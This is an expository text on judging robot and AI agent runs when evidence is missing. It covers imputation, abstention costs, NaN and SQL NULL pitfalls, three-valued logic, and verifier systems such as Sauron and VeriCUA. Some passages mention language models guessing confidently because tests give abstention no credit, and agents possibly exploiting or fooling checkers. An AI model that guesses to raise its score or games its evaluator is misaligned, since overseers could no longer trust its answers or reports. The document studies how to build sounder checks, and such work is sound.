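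The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) advised against using last observation carried forward (LOCF), which replaces a missing measurement with the participant's last recorded one, for a trial's main analysis unless its assumptions are scientifically justified. *Allowing for uncertainty due to missing and LOCF imputed outcomes in meta‐analysis* calls those assumptions very restrictive and usually unrealistic. The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says that trials still report poorly how they handled missing data.

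Carrying a value forward is sound if the log records the quantity only when it changes. For example, if the gripper's last command was "close", that command stays in force until a new one arrives.

Carried-forward values are also less dangerous if someone can identify them later. In *Long-Term Add-On Use of a Fixed Multicomponent Formulation Containing Palmitoylethanolamide and Acetyl-L-Carnitine*, a 2026 study of 150 patients with fibromyalgia, the dataset contained scores dated after patients had stopped treatment. Because the records showed when each patient had stopped, the researchers could exclude those scores from the main analysis, which left 64 real assessments at month 15. Nobody can make this correction to a robot log that repeats 12 newtons without marking the repeated values as carried forward.

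### The case for estimating

An evaluator who drops the three runs with lost peaks instead of estimating them is still assuming that the other seven are typical. The evaluator could instead report the worst and best cases, but with many gaps the range may be too wide to be useful. An estimate can fill the gaps in the log using knowledge about the robot, the mug and the sensor.

A single best prediction is not enough, even from a good model, because it follows the model's pattern too closely. *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions* calls regression imputation, which fills each gap with the value a model predicts from other variables, "probably the most dangerous" of the simple methods. In the ozone data, the values predicted from sunlight lay exactly on a line, and adding them raised the correlation between ozone and sunlight from 0.35 to 0.39. Machine-learning models have the same weakness when they supply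 only their best guess. A model trained on ordinary grasps would produce a smooth, believable force curve for the mug, with no sign of a slip.

*Multiple imputation* deals with this by filling each gap several times with random draws. van Buuren (2007), in *Multiple imputation of discrete and continuous data by fully conditional specification*, sets out what the filled-in values should preserve: the structure of the data, the uncertainty about that structure, and any knowledge of how the data went missing. For the ten runs, this means drawing each lost peak from a range of forces above 18 newtons. Suppose five rounds of draws give average peaks of 14.2, 14.8, 15.0, 15.4 and 15.6 newtons. The combined estimate is their mean, 15.0, and its variance is

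T = W + (1 + 1/m) B

where m is the number of rounds, W is the usual squared standard error averaged over the rounds, and B is the variance between the five results. If W is 3.0, then B is 0.30 and T is 3.36. The standard error rises from 1.73 to 1.83, and the increase is the price of not knowing the three peaks.

For the verdict on a single run, each draw is a possible course of events, like a member of W(E), the set of everything that could have left this evidence. If a lost peak comes out above 20 newtons in three rounds of five, the method has given a rough probability that the robot broke the limit, but has not settled whether it did. That probability depends heavily on the model, because the recorded peaks don't show how far above 18 newtons the lost ones went. For this reason the National Research Council wanted every trial report to include a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the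 calculation under other assumptions about why data are missing.

*State estimation* combines a physical model of how things move with readings from several sensors. Robots and aircraft routinely use it, most famously in the form of the Kalman filter. At each step the filter predicts the next state and how uncertain the prediction is, then corrects both with the new measurement. If a measurement is missing, the filter skips the correction, and the uncertainty grows until readings return.

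A simple version for the mug treats the grip force as a random walk that drifts by about s newtons between one reading and the next. If the force was a before a gap of n steps and b after it, the chance that it went above a limit L somewhere in between is

P = exp(−2(L − a)(L − b) / (n s²))

With a = 12, b = 13, L = 20, n = 100 and s = 0.5, this comes to about 1%. If s is 1 newton, it is about 33%. The result therefore depends on s, which someone has to measure. The formula also assumes that the force changes gradually, which would be false if a slipping mug made the fingers clench.

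Another sensor can provide a much better estimate than a formula. The current in the gripper's motor rises with the force of the grip, though friction in the gears makes the relation less exact. If engineers have calibrated the current against a good force sensor, and the current stayed level throughout the two seconds, they have strong evidence that the fingers didn't clench. *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions* observes that when a prediction is close to perfect, the information was never really missing, only stored in another form. Estimation works best in this case, and the result is close to an ordinary measurement.

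*Prediction-powered inference*, a more recent statistical method, uses a model's estimates for many cases and corrects them with accurate measurements of a few. Suppose a model that reads motor current flags 60 of 1,000 runs, or 6%, as breaking the force limit. The laboratory also fitted a reference sensor on 100 runs chosen at random, and the sensor found 9 violations. In those 100 runs, the model flagged 5 of the violations and raised no false alarms. It therefore missed violations in 4% of the checked runs, so the corrected rate is 6% + 4% = 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 14%. The 100 checked runs alone would give 9%, with a wider interval of about 3% to 15%.

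The method is appealing because a bad model widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the checked runs were chosen at random. But it estimates only a rate for the whole collection. It doesn't show which of the other 900 runs broke the limit, so it can't give the verdict on the mug.

These methods suggest four conditions for letting an estimate into a verdict:

- The log labels the value as an estimate.
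- The estimate comes with its uncertainty, and the checker uses it. A peak of 13 newtons give or take 2 supports a pass under the 20-newton limit, but 17 give or take 5 does not.
- Someone has tested the model on cases like this one.
- The original gap stays on record, so that others can redo the estimate or reject it.

Testing is the hardest of these. A common test is to hide some recorded readings and see how well the model restores them. If the sensor cuts out above 18 newtons, all the hidden readings lie below that, so a model could restore them perfectly and still be useless at estimating the stronger forces the sensor missed. Testing those estimates requires a reference sensor that keeps working under hard squeezes.

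### Keeping "no value" apart from a value

Aircraft makers have dealt with the labelling problem for decades. ARINC 429, a standard for sending data between the electronic units of an airliner, puts each value in a 32-bit word and uses two of the bits to show the value's status. For ordinary binary numbers, the two bits indicate normal operation, a functional test, a failure warning or "no computed data". A unit sends "no computed data" when it is working but has no valid value, as when an aircraft moves too slowly for its airspeed to be measured. It sends a failure warning when it has detected a fault. This resembles the distinction between an unknown and a check error.

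Marking a value as doubtful helps only if the next system passes that information on. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a long stall. Its stall warning relied on the angle at which air met the wing, and the aircraft's systems treated that angle as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. During the stall, the measured speed fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning returned when the nose came down and the speed readings became valid again. The pilots could not tell from the silence alone whether the aircraft was no longer stalled or the warning lacked valid data.

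Most programming languages have a marker called NaN, short for "not a number", which is part of the standard format for decimal values in computers. Calculations usually pass it on: 12 plus NaN is NaN. This fits the view in the textbook section *2.2 Concepts in incomplete data* that a mean is undefined while any of its values is missing. Comparisons are a trap, though. Asking whether NaN is below 20, or whether it is 20 or more, gives "false" both times. If the force log reads 12, NaN, 13, the verdict depends on how the programmer happened to phrase the rule:

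| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Fail the run if any reading is 20 or more. | Pass |
| Pass the run only if every reading is below 20. | Failure |
| Find the highest reading, skipping NaN, and pass the run if it is below 20. | Pass |

The last rule is easy to write by accident, because pandas, a Python library for data tables, skips NaN by default when it computes a maximum or an average. NaN can also be lost when data move between programs. JSON, a common text format for logs, has no NaN, so JavaScript writes "null" instead. JavaScript then treats that null as zero when comparing it with 20, so the missing reading passes the force limit check. SQL databases have their own NULL, with different rules.

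NaN also doesn't record why a reading is missing, so a log needs a separate status field to distinguish a dead sensor from a lost radio packet. A checker for the grip force can avoid the problem in the table by testing explicitly for gaps. If it finds a gap and no real reading broke the limit, the verdict stays unknown unless an estimate that meets the four conditions settles it.

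## When a checker should decline to judge, and how it can look again

A checker that estimates a 0.78 chance that the mug is in the drawer still has to return a verdict. The best choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and whether the checker can get more evidence before it answers. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived the basic rule for abstaining in a 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*.

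### The cost of each verdict

In the simplest case, a correct verdict has no penalty, a wrong one has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of t. If the most likely verdict has a probability m of being right, its expected penalty is 1 − m. The checker should therefore give that verdict when 1 − m is less than t, and otherwise abstain. With t = 0.2, the verdict must have more than an 80% chance of being right. When there are only two possible verdicts, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so abstaining never lowers the expected penalty if t is 0.5 or more.

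The two errors rarely cost the same. In a filter for training data, for example, a false pass usually does more harm. Suppose a false pass costs 5, a false fail costs 1 and an "unknown" costs 0.5. If p is the chance that the run succeeded, the average costs are:

| Verdict | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Pass | 5(1 − p) |
| Failure | p |
| Unknown | 0.5 |

A pass has a lower expected loss than "unknown" when 5(1 − p) < 0.5, which means p > 0.9. A failure does when p < 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.9, the checker should abstain. In the earlier examples, not seeing a mug in a clear view of the table gave p = 0.97, which is enough for a pass. The partial view gave 0.78 and the mostly blocked view 0.63, so both runs are "unknown".

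A checker that had to choose between pass and failure would switch at p = 5/6, where the expected loss from either verdict is also 5/6, or about 0.83. An "unknown" with a larger loss would never be worth using. If a false pass has loss a and a false fail has loss b, this limit is ab/(a + b).

These losses depend on how the verdict is used. A developer with plenty of recordings loses almost nothing by dropping a doubtful one, but a robot that can't continue without a verdict loses time. If the checker stores p with its verdict, each user can weigh the losses for their own case.

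The rule can also pass a run when the recording contains no evidence. For the robot with the 97% success rate, passing a run filmed by a fully blocked camera has the lowest expected loss. That may be fine for deciding whether to reopen the drawer, but in a benchmark it would be circular, because every blocked run would add a success to the record that justified the pass. An evaluator can avoid this by starting every robot at p = 0.5. A view that catches only 10% of stray mugs then raises p to 0.53, so the verdict is "unknown", while the clear view raises it to 0.95, so the run passes.

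### Fewer verdicts, fewer errors

Abstaining lowers the error rate among the remaining verdicts, but it also lowers coverage, the share of runs that get a pass or a failure. Suppose a checker sorts 1,000 runs into four groups: 400 with a 0.97 chance of success, 200 with 0.85, 150 with 0.60 and 250 with 0.04. With the costs above, and a switch from failure to pass at 0.83, the results are:

| Groups that get a pass or a failure | Coverage | Error rate among those verdicts | Total cost |
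|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 100% | 14.2% | 310 |
| All but the 0.60 group | 85% | 6.1% | 295 |
| Only the 0.97 and 0.04 groups | 65% | 3.4% | 245 |
| Only the 0.97 group | 40% | 3.0% | 360 |

The third row follows the cost rule and has the lowest cost. The fourth row has a slightly lower error rate, but there the checker abstains on 250 runs that were almost certainly failures. A checker can look accurate by judging only the easy runs, so its error rate means little without its coverage.

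All of this assumes that the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of runs given a 0.9 chance of success do succeed. If a checker reports 0.95 for runs that succeed only 80% of the time, it passes them at an average loss of 1, twice the loss from abstaining. An evaluator can find this error by grouping labelled runs by reported probability and counting the successes in each group.

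Successes have to be counted separately for blocked and clear recordings. Suppose a checker reports a 0.95 chance of success for each of 900 clear runs and 100 blocked ones. If 873 of the clear runs and 77 of the blocked ones succeed, the total is 950 out of 1,000 and the checker looks perfectly calibrated. But only 77% of the blocked runs succeeded, so the checker should have abstained on them.

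### When guessing scores better than "unknown"

The usual way of marking tests discourages abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Since a wrong guess loses nothing, a model that always guesses scores higher than a similar model that admits when it is unsure. The paper argues that false statements persist in language models partly because developers tune the models to do well on such tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that two common tests for models, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, don't offer "I don't know" as an option.

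The incentive to guess is stronger for a checker than for a model answering open questions. A blind guess between pass and failure is right about half the time, compared with about once in 365 tries for a guess at someone's birthday. A checker that judges 80 clear runs correctly and abstains on 20 blocked ones scores 80. A second checker that also passes all 20 blocked runs, 12 of which succeeded, scores 92. But under the penalties above, the first checker's abstentions add up to 10 and the second's eight false passes add up to 40.

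A penalty for wrong answers removes the advantage of guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "unknown" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). Kalai and colleagues propose stating this confidence threshold and the matching penalty in the question. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), so a test designed to elicit answers only above 90% confidence should deduct 9 points for a mistake.

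The field of software verification has scored its tools this way for years. A software verifier is a program that tries to prove that another program has some property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, or to find a case where the property fails. The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) compares these tools every year. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition ran 61 verifiers for C programs on 36,402 tasks. The 2024 report, *Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024), gives the scoring and describes it as unchanged since 2021. The SV-COMP results page for 2026 still refers to that report.

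| Verifier's answer | Points if correct | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True: the program has the property | +2 | −32 |
| False: the program violates the property | +1 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

One wrong answer cancels 16 correct answers of the same kind. If a verifier's "true" answer is correct with probability q, it scores 2q − 32(1 − q) points on average, which is positive only when q is above 16/17, or about 94%. The threshold for "false" is the same. "Unknown" here means any failure to compute a result, so a verifier scores 0 whether it crashes or reports that it can't tell.

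To earn points, the verifier must also supply a *witness*, such as a set of inputs that triggers the error. According to UNSW's course *Software Security Analysis* (2026), the answer counts as correct only if at least one separate tool confirms the witness. A verifier that guesses without a good witness therefore risks the penalty with no chance of earning points.

Training rewards can have a similar effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training language models with a reward for "I don't know" as well as for correct answers. Moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers considerably without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. For a checker with two verdicts, where a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a reward below 0.5 for "unknown" would change nothing, because the likelier verdict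 already earns at least 0.5 on average. A reward close to 1 would teach the checker to abstain on nearly everything.

### An exit for model graders

Anthropic's 2026 guide to evaluating agents advises developers to let a model grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks enough information, rather than make something up. The advice is easy to follow, and the large effect of permissive prompts on vision models suggests that it helps.

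A grader that is allowed to decline may do so too often. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues offered "Cannot determine" as an answer to questions about their computer-generated rooms, GPT-4o chose it for a quarter of the questions that could be answered from the image. A grader that behaved like this would pass its hardest cases on to whoever handles the unknowns, and its accuracy on the rest would overstate its ability.

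*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) doesn't let its checker, Sauron, decline to judge. Sauron's instructions state, "There is no abstention." If the evidence can't decide a criterion, Sauron has to mark it as not met, flag the missing evidence and write a note for human reviewers that describes exactly what is missing. The note is a good idea even for a checker that may answer "unknown", because "the arm covers the drawer from second 12 to the end" takes more work to write than "can't tell", and someone can check it against the recording.

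### Pairs of recordings that test abstention

Testing whether a checker abstains on the right runs requires some runs that nobody could judge because the evidence is missing. Each of these needs an otherwise identical run that includes the evidence.

For the mug, an evaluator can film each run with two cameras, one that the arm blocks and one with a clear view into the drawer. The checker gets one recording at a time. The right answer is "unknown" for the blocked recording and the mug's actual outcome for the clear one. Both sets of recordings need to include successes and failures. It also helps to add recordings in which the arm blocks something irrelevant, such as the far wall, because otherwise a checker could score well by answering "unknown" whenever an arm fills much of the picture.

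Sanayei and colleagues built a similar test for a different purpose. From recorded runs of a personal-assistant agent, they made 637 pairs, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault, such as a deleted step or a false claim of success. Each pair had one version with the fault and one without. The main score was the rate of correct verdicts on the faulty versions minus the rate of false alarms on the clean ones. The team also screened the pairs for leftover evidence. Before deleting a step from the log, for instance, they checked that no identical step elsewhere could satisfy the criterion. A test of abstention needs the same screening, since a later frame or a reflection in a window could reveal where the mug went.

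Suppose a checker abstains on 80 of 100 unjudgeable recordings and on 10 of their 100 judgeable twins. Its recall is 80%, and its precision is 80 out of 90, or 89%. If 50 of 1,000 runs in ordinary use are unjudgeable (5%), the checker abstains on 40 of them and on 95 of the other 950, so its precision falls to 30%. A test report should therefore also give the rate of needless abstention, here 10%, so that readers can work out the precision for their own mix of runs.

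### What another look is worth

Instead of returning pass, failure or "unknown", a checker can sometimes gather more evidence. You et al. distinguish passive judges, which work from a fixed set of material, from active ones, which can reread files, query a system or rerun a step before deciding. They compared five active judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, but those benchmarks mostly involve picking which of several answers people prefer, and the choice seldom depends on missing evidence.

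The penalties from the beginning of this section also determine how much another look is worth. Take the mostly blocked view, where p is 0.63 and the verdict "unknown" has a penalty of 0.5. Suppose a second camera would detect 95% of the mugs left on the table. If it shows a mug there, the run has failed. If it doesn't, the checker can pass the run, and it will wrongly pass 0.37 × 0.05, or about 1.9%, of the runs with this view. The average penalty drops to 5 × 0.0185, or about 0.09, so the second look is worth up to 0.41 per run. A second camera that the arm blocks as badly as the first would nearly always leave the verdict at "unknown". It would lower the average penalty only to 0.48, so it would be worth just 0.02 per run.

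So the evidence has to be able to change the verdict. Cropping the picture helped slightly on FailBench, but it can't provide such evidence when an arm hides the mug.

A robot with a camera on its wrist can move the camera to get a better view. In *More Views, More Problems?* (Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi, 2026), a robot arm photographed tools and 3D-printed copies of them from many angles, and vision models described each picture. With Qwen 2.5 VL, the best view gave a better description than the fixed view from above for up to 70% of the real tools. For example, the model recognised metal tweezers that it had called tongs from above. But finding the best view required comparing every description with the correct one, which a robot in ordinary use can't do. The average score across all angles was often lower than the score for the view from above. When GPT-4.1 merged the descriptions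 into one, the result was usually better than the average but not as good as the description from the best view. It described one printed wing nut as a "black three-blade boat propeller".

These were descriptions of objects, and the results might differ for FailBench-style verdicts. Still, a checker for the mug would probably do better by choosing one view that shows the inside of the drawer than by merging accounts of several views that don't.

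Looking again can also change what is being checked. The robot has to open the drawer to see the mug, so before anyone touches the drawer, the checker should determine whether it is closed.

### Reading the state of the system

On a computer, a checker can often read the result directly from a file or a database. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to check 1,000 agent tasks in 33 desktop programs. For each program, an AI agent wrote a module of commands that return the program's internal state, such as a browser's bookmarks or a spreadsheet's contents. Each task has about seven checks that call these commands after the agent being tested has finished.

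These scripts matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 runs. A language model that read the agent's log and picked out screenshots to inspect matched the human verdict on 95. Some mistakes are almost invisible in a screenshot. For example, an agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, and only the file shows the difference clearly.

Running such a script takes little compute, so most of the work lies in getting it right. Wei and colleagues tried their scripts on 450 easy runs and compared the results with a language model's verdicts. The two disagreed on 159 runs, and the script was wrong in 76 of those. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76, most of them in one round. Agreement with people on the 120 runs rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The comparison would have missed any mistake that the script and the language model shared.

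The comparison also favours scripts, since the benchmark contains only tasks that scripts can check. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with at least one criterion that required looking at the picture, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two particular boxes. Separately, an agent that never saved its work might wrongly pass, because in programs where saving matters, the test software tries to save the file after the agent stops.

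Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe a checker from Google that can use both screens and stored state, and that may abstain. It works in four steps:

1. It looks around the device or recording to learn which programs, folders and databases there are.
2. It writes a list of requirements from the task, and marks which ones are essential.
3. It picks a check for each open requirement, such as reading a file or zooming in on a screenshot, and uses the result to choose the next check.
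4. Fixed rules turn the findings into MET, UNMET or UNKNOWN for each requirement.

Every finding has to cite a check that the software ran. The checker can use the agent's own report of success to decide where to look, but not to mark a requirement MET. On a live device, MET needs one confirmation from stored data, and UNMET needs two separate checks that contradict the requirement. If the essential requirements remain unsettled, the checker abstains.

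Sun and colleagues tested it on a phone, a desktop computer and a set of scientific programs, using each benchmark's official script as the reference. They compared it with a vision-language model that sees the final screenshot and always gives a verdict.

| Test environment | Vision model: accuracy | VeriCUA: coverage | VeriCUA: accuracy when it gives a verdict | VeriCUA: accuracy with abstentions counted as failures |
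|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% | 82% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% | 78% | 88.7% | 79.5% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific programs) | 71.6% | 70% | 91.6% | 86.4% |

The last column can be misleading because it counts an abstention as correct whenever the run had failed. On ScienceBoard, where the agent failed 76.3% of the tasks, a checker that always answered "failure" would have scored higher than the vision model. The reference labels also contain errors. Of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false passes on OSWorld, about 18 were runs that the official script had wrongly failed.

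The phone tests show most directly what access to stored state adds. Sun and colleagues ran the checker once with only the screen and once with commands for reading files and databases as well. The published rates correspond to these counts for 74 runs:

| | Screen only | Screen and stored state |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passes | 19 | 29 |
| Correct failures | 10 | 29 |
| False passes | 3 | 3 |
| False fails | 1 | 0 |
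| Unknown | 41 | 13 |

Coverage rose from 45% to 82%, and the number of false passes stayed the same. In a separate set of phone runs, the team varied how many times the checker reviewed each run. Adding a review with access to screenshots and image files raised coverage to 87%, which helped more than repeating the same kind of review.

A check on a live phone used about 39,000 tokens (the word fragments that language model providers charge for) and took 97 seconds. A checker that wrote a single script for each task needed about 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds, and was 82.4% accurate.

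The extra effort helped much less on finished recordings, where there is no live system to query. On OSReward, a collection with human labels, VeriCUA used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per recording, while three simpler judges together used about 34,000. VeriCUA was 87.2% accurate, but a single call to the same underlying model, with OSReward's own instructions, reached 87.0%. The gap was wider on the hardest recordings, 70.4% against 57.0%, though one call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 reached 69.7%. When a recording is inconclusive, this version of VeriCUA returns the quick judgement it made before exploring. It did this for 23% of the WebArena recordings, and a user who sees only the final verdict can't tell which ones.

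### Checking each claim against its source

A checker that can look anywhere may still misread what it finds, or report something it never found. Sauron therefore separates the search for evidence from the check on that evidence. In one example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. One criterion is that the Amazon total in the report matches the account data.

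A small model first groups criteria that probably depend on the same evidence, so one session can handle them together. A larger model, the investigator, then searches the agent's log and the final files with queries that return only short extracts. It finds a total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data. For each finding, it submits a claim and the exact location of the supporting evidence.

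A separate part of the system checks each claim against its cited source. A simple claim about a stored value needs only a mechanical comparison. A claim that needs interpretation goes to another model call, which receives the claim and the cited passage but none of the investigator's reasoning. If the source can't be found, as with a claim that the agent emailed the report, the system rejects the claim and gives the reason. After these checks, the investigator can propose a verdict, and a final check accepts it only if the verified claims support it. Here the totals differ, so the criterion is UNMET, and the system stores a receipt with the claims and their sources.

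Sauron is strict about claims that something is missing. A claim that the agent never used a certain tool requires checking every recorded tool call, and a text search that returns nothing doesn't count as proof.

Each session has a limit on steps, tokens and time. When a session reaches its limit, any criteria still open become UNMET, with a marker for missing evidence. Sanayei and colleagues call this the conservative default. Whether or not it is the right default, the marker distinguishes these cases from proven failures, as long as the program reading the verdicts doesn't discard it.

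The main test used 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent, with 2,586 criteria that people had labelled as met or not met. It scored each checker on how well it found unmet criteria, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron scored 0.96 and the next best checker, Gandalf, scored 0.92. Checking all the criteria cost $298 with Sauron, or about 12 cents per criterion, and $388 with Gandalf. Autorubric, which read only the agent's final response, cost $76 and scored 0.65.

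Sanayei and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, on a smaller set of 860 criteria:

| Change | Effect on F1 | Cost relative to the full system |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the agent's log | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole log at once instead of short extracts | +0.01 | 3.03 |
| No checking of claims | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| A separate session for each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63 |

Access to the right evidence mattered far more than checking the claims, which accounted for 40% of the cost and added 0.03. Checking may matter more if an agent is trying to fool the checker. In the 637 pairs with planted faults, Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Autorubric, given the full log, caught 84% and raised false alarms on 13%. But the faults were edits to old recordings, and Sanayei and colleagues say they haven't tested Sauron against an agent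 trained to exploit it.

The 0.96 is weak evidence of how well Sauron handles an unknown. The annotators could see the whole log and all the files, every criterion got one of two labels, and the scoring counted any abstention as an error. The team reviewed all 65 disagreements between Sauron and the annotators and found that only three concerned what the evidence showed. The others were about how to read the criterion, like the dispute over a drawer that is 4 millimetres open. The situation is different when a robot's arm blocks the camera, and Sanayei and colleagues limit their method to reliably recorded evidence.

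### Asking a person

A person can settle some of the remaining unknowns, but only if they see more than the checker did or see the same thing more clearly. Watching the recording of the mug again wouldn't help because the view is blocked, so the person would have to open the drawer. When a frame is just unclear, like the one with the pale strip, having a person look at it may be enough.

The amount of human review time depends mostly on how often the checker abstains needlessly. In the example with 5% unjudgeable runs, the checker would send 135 of every 1,000 runs to a person. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take four and a half hours, and more than three of those hours would go to runs the checker could have judged itself. Halving the rate of needless abstention would save about an hour and a half.

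If people review only the unknowns, they will never find the checker's confident mistakes. They also need to judge a random sample of the passes and failures. They should do this before seeing the checker's verdicts, because the annotators in the Microsoft study changed many of their answers after reading a verdict. The same sample provides the labelled runs needed to test calibration.

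## Combining several checks when some are unknown

A second look or a human reviewer will settle some unknown criteria but rarely all of them. Whoever ranks or trains the robot still wants one verdict for the run. In the mug run, the drawer is closed, but the mug's location and the peak grip force are unknown. The rule for combining these three results determines whether the run counts as a pass, a failure or an unknown.

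### Kleene's three-valued tables

The usual rule goes back to the logician Stephen Kleene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* connects his work of 1938 with partiality in computation, where a calculation may never return an answer. If one of two calculations has already returned "false", then "both are true" is false, and nobody has to wait for the other. Kleene's strong tables for "and" and "or" apply this idea throughout (the order of A and B makes no difference):

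| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

The table for "not" is shorter:

| A | not A |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| unknown | unknown |
| false | true |

If true is 1, unknown is ½ and false is 0, then "A and B" is the minimum of the two values, "A or B" is the maximum, and "not A" is 1 − A.

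The mug run has to meet all three criteria, so the rule is "and". The values are ½ for the mug, 1 for the drawer and ½ for the force. The minimum is ½, so the run is unknown. If the force reading were 23 newtons, the third value would be 0 and the run would fail. As under the TTCN-3 ranking, one clear failure means the run fails regardless of what the camera missed, and a single unknown prevents a pass. If the person had told the robot to put the mug in the drawer or on the shelf, the rule would be "or", and a clear view of the mug on the shelf would be enough for a pass, even with the drawer hidden.

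The ½ is a label, not a probability. If two independent criteria each have a 50% chance of being met, the chance that both are met is 25%, but the minimum of ½ and ½ is still ½.

Kleene also described weak tables, in which one unknown part makes the whole statement unknown. A run that failed with a reading of 23 newtons would then be marked unknown because nobody saw where the mug went. That discards a valid failure, so the strong tables suit a checker better.

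### Answers that the tables miss

A known weakness of Kleene's tables is that "A or not A" comes out unknown whenever A is unknown. The mug is either in the drawer or not in the drawer, but when we don't know which, both options have the value ½, and "or" takes the maximum, which is still ½. No statement built from "and", "or" and "not" is true under every assignment of values, because all three return ½ when every input is ½. This is why *Many-Valued Logics*, an encyclopedia article, lists Kleene's strong logic among those with no logical truths.

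The same weakness can hide a real failure in criteria more realistic than "A or not A". Suppose the robot has to put a mug and a bowl in the drawer. The camera records one of them falling behind the cabinet, but the arm hides which one. "The mug is in the drawer" and "the bowl is in the drawer" are then both unknown, so the table for "and" returns unknown. But the run has certainly failed, because one of the two objects is behind the cabinet.

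The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a remedy in 1966, which he called supervaluation. List every way of replacing the unknowns with true or false that the evidence allows, and work out the whole statement for each by ordinary logic. If it is true every time, the verdict is true. If it is false every time, the verdict is false, and a mixture leaves it unknown. For the mug and the bowl, the evidence allows two cases:

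| Mug in the drawer | Bowl in the drawer | Both in the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | false |
| false | true | false |

The verdict is therefore "failure". Supervaluation amounts to applying the earlier definition of the verdicts to the whole run instead of to each criterion separately. That definition uses W(E), the set of everything that could have left this evidence.

Supervaluation takes more work. Twenty unknown criteria have about a million combinations, and each further criterion doubles the number. A computer can handle a million, so the harder part is usually specifying which combinations the evidence rules out. A checker can use Kleene's tables first, since a definite answer from them always agrees with supervaluation, and list the cases only if the result is unknown. The original mug run is unknown by either method, because the mug may have landed or missed and the force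 may have stayed low or spiked, in any combination.

### Two default rules in SQL

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, uses Kleene's strong tables. It marks a missing value as NULL, and comparing NULL with a number gives unknown. But a query must either return a row or leave it out, so SQL also has two opposite rules for turning an unknown into an action.

Suppose a laboratory stores the peak grip force of 1,000 runs and enters NULL wherever the force record has a gap. In 940 runs the peak is below 20 newtons, in 20 it is 20 or more, and 40 runs have NULL. A WHERE clause selects the rows that a query returns:

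| Condition | Rows returned |
|---|---|
| `WHERE peak_force < 20` | 940 |
| `WHERE NOT (peak_force < 20)` | 20 |
| `WHERE peak_force < 20 OR peak_force >= 20` | 960 |
| `WHERE peak_force IS NULL` | 40 |

WHERE keeps a row only if its condition is true, so it drops the 40 unknown runs from both the list of passes and the list of failures. The third query is a practical example of "A or not A". Subtracting the 940 passes from the 1,000 runs to count failures gives 60 instead of 20.

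By contrast, a CHECK constraint, which restricts what goes into a table, rejects a new row only if the condition is false. With `CHECK (peak_force < 20)`, the database rejects a run with a peak of 23 newtons but accepts one whose peak is NULL.

Both rules are useful. Someone who queries for safe runs wants runs known to be safe, and someone who adds a constraint may want to leave a field empty until the value arrives. But confusing the two can lead to errors. An engineer who sees the constraint might assume that every run in the table stayed below 20 newtons, even though the table includes the mug run. Declaring the column NOT NULL would keep that run out, but it might tempt a programmer to enter a zero just to get the row accepted.

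### Verdicts while the run continues

So far the run was over. A checker may also have to give a verdict during the run, for example to stop a robot that squeezes too hard. This is the subject of *runtime verification*, in which a program called a monitor watches a system as it works. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, base the monitor's verdict on all the ways in which the run could continue:

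- true, if every continuation meets the criterion;
- false, if no continuation meets it;
- inconclusive, otherwise.

LTL stands for linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Bauer and colleagues argue that using only two truth values would be misleading. In their example, a certain bad event must not happen until a program has called its start-up function. The verdict becomes permanently false if the bad event comes first, and permanently true if the function call does. Until one of them happens, a monitor with two values still has to report true or false, and if it reports "true", a reader can't tell whether that verdict is final.

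For the gripper, take the criterion "the force is always below 20 newtons". One reading of 23 refutes it. A thousand readings of 12 don't confirm it, because the next could be 23. "The drawer closes eventually" is the reverse. One frame with the drawer shut confirms it, but a drawer that is still open might close in the next second. The pattern depends on the wording of the criterion, as these four show for a run with no fixed end and a monitor that misses nothing:

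| Criterion | What confirms it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The force is always below 20 newtons. | Nothing | One reading of 20 or more |
| The drawer closes eventually. | One sight of it closed | Nothing |
| The drawer closes within 60 seconds. | One sight of it closed in that time | 60 seconds with the drawer open |
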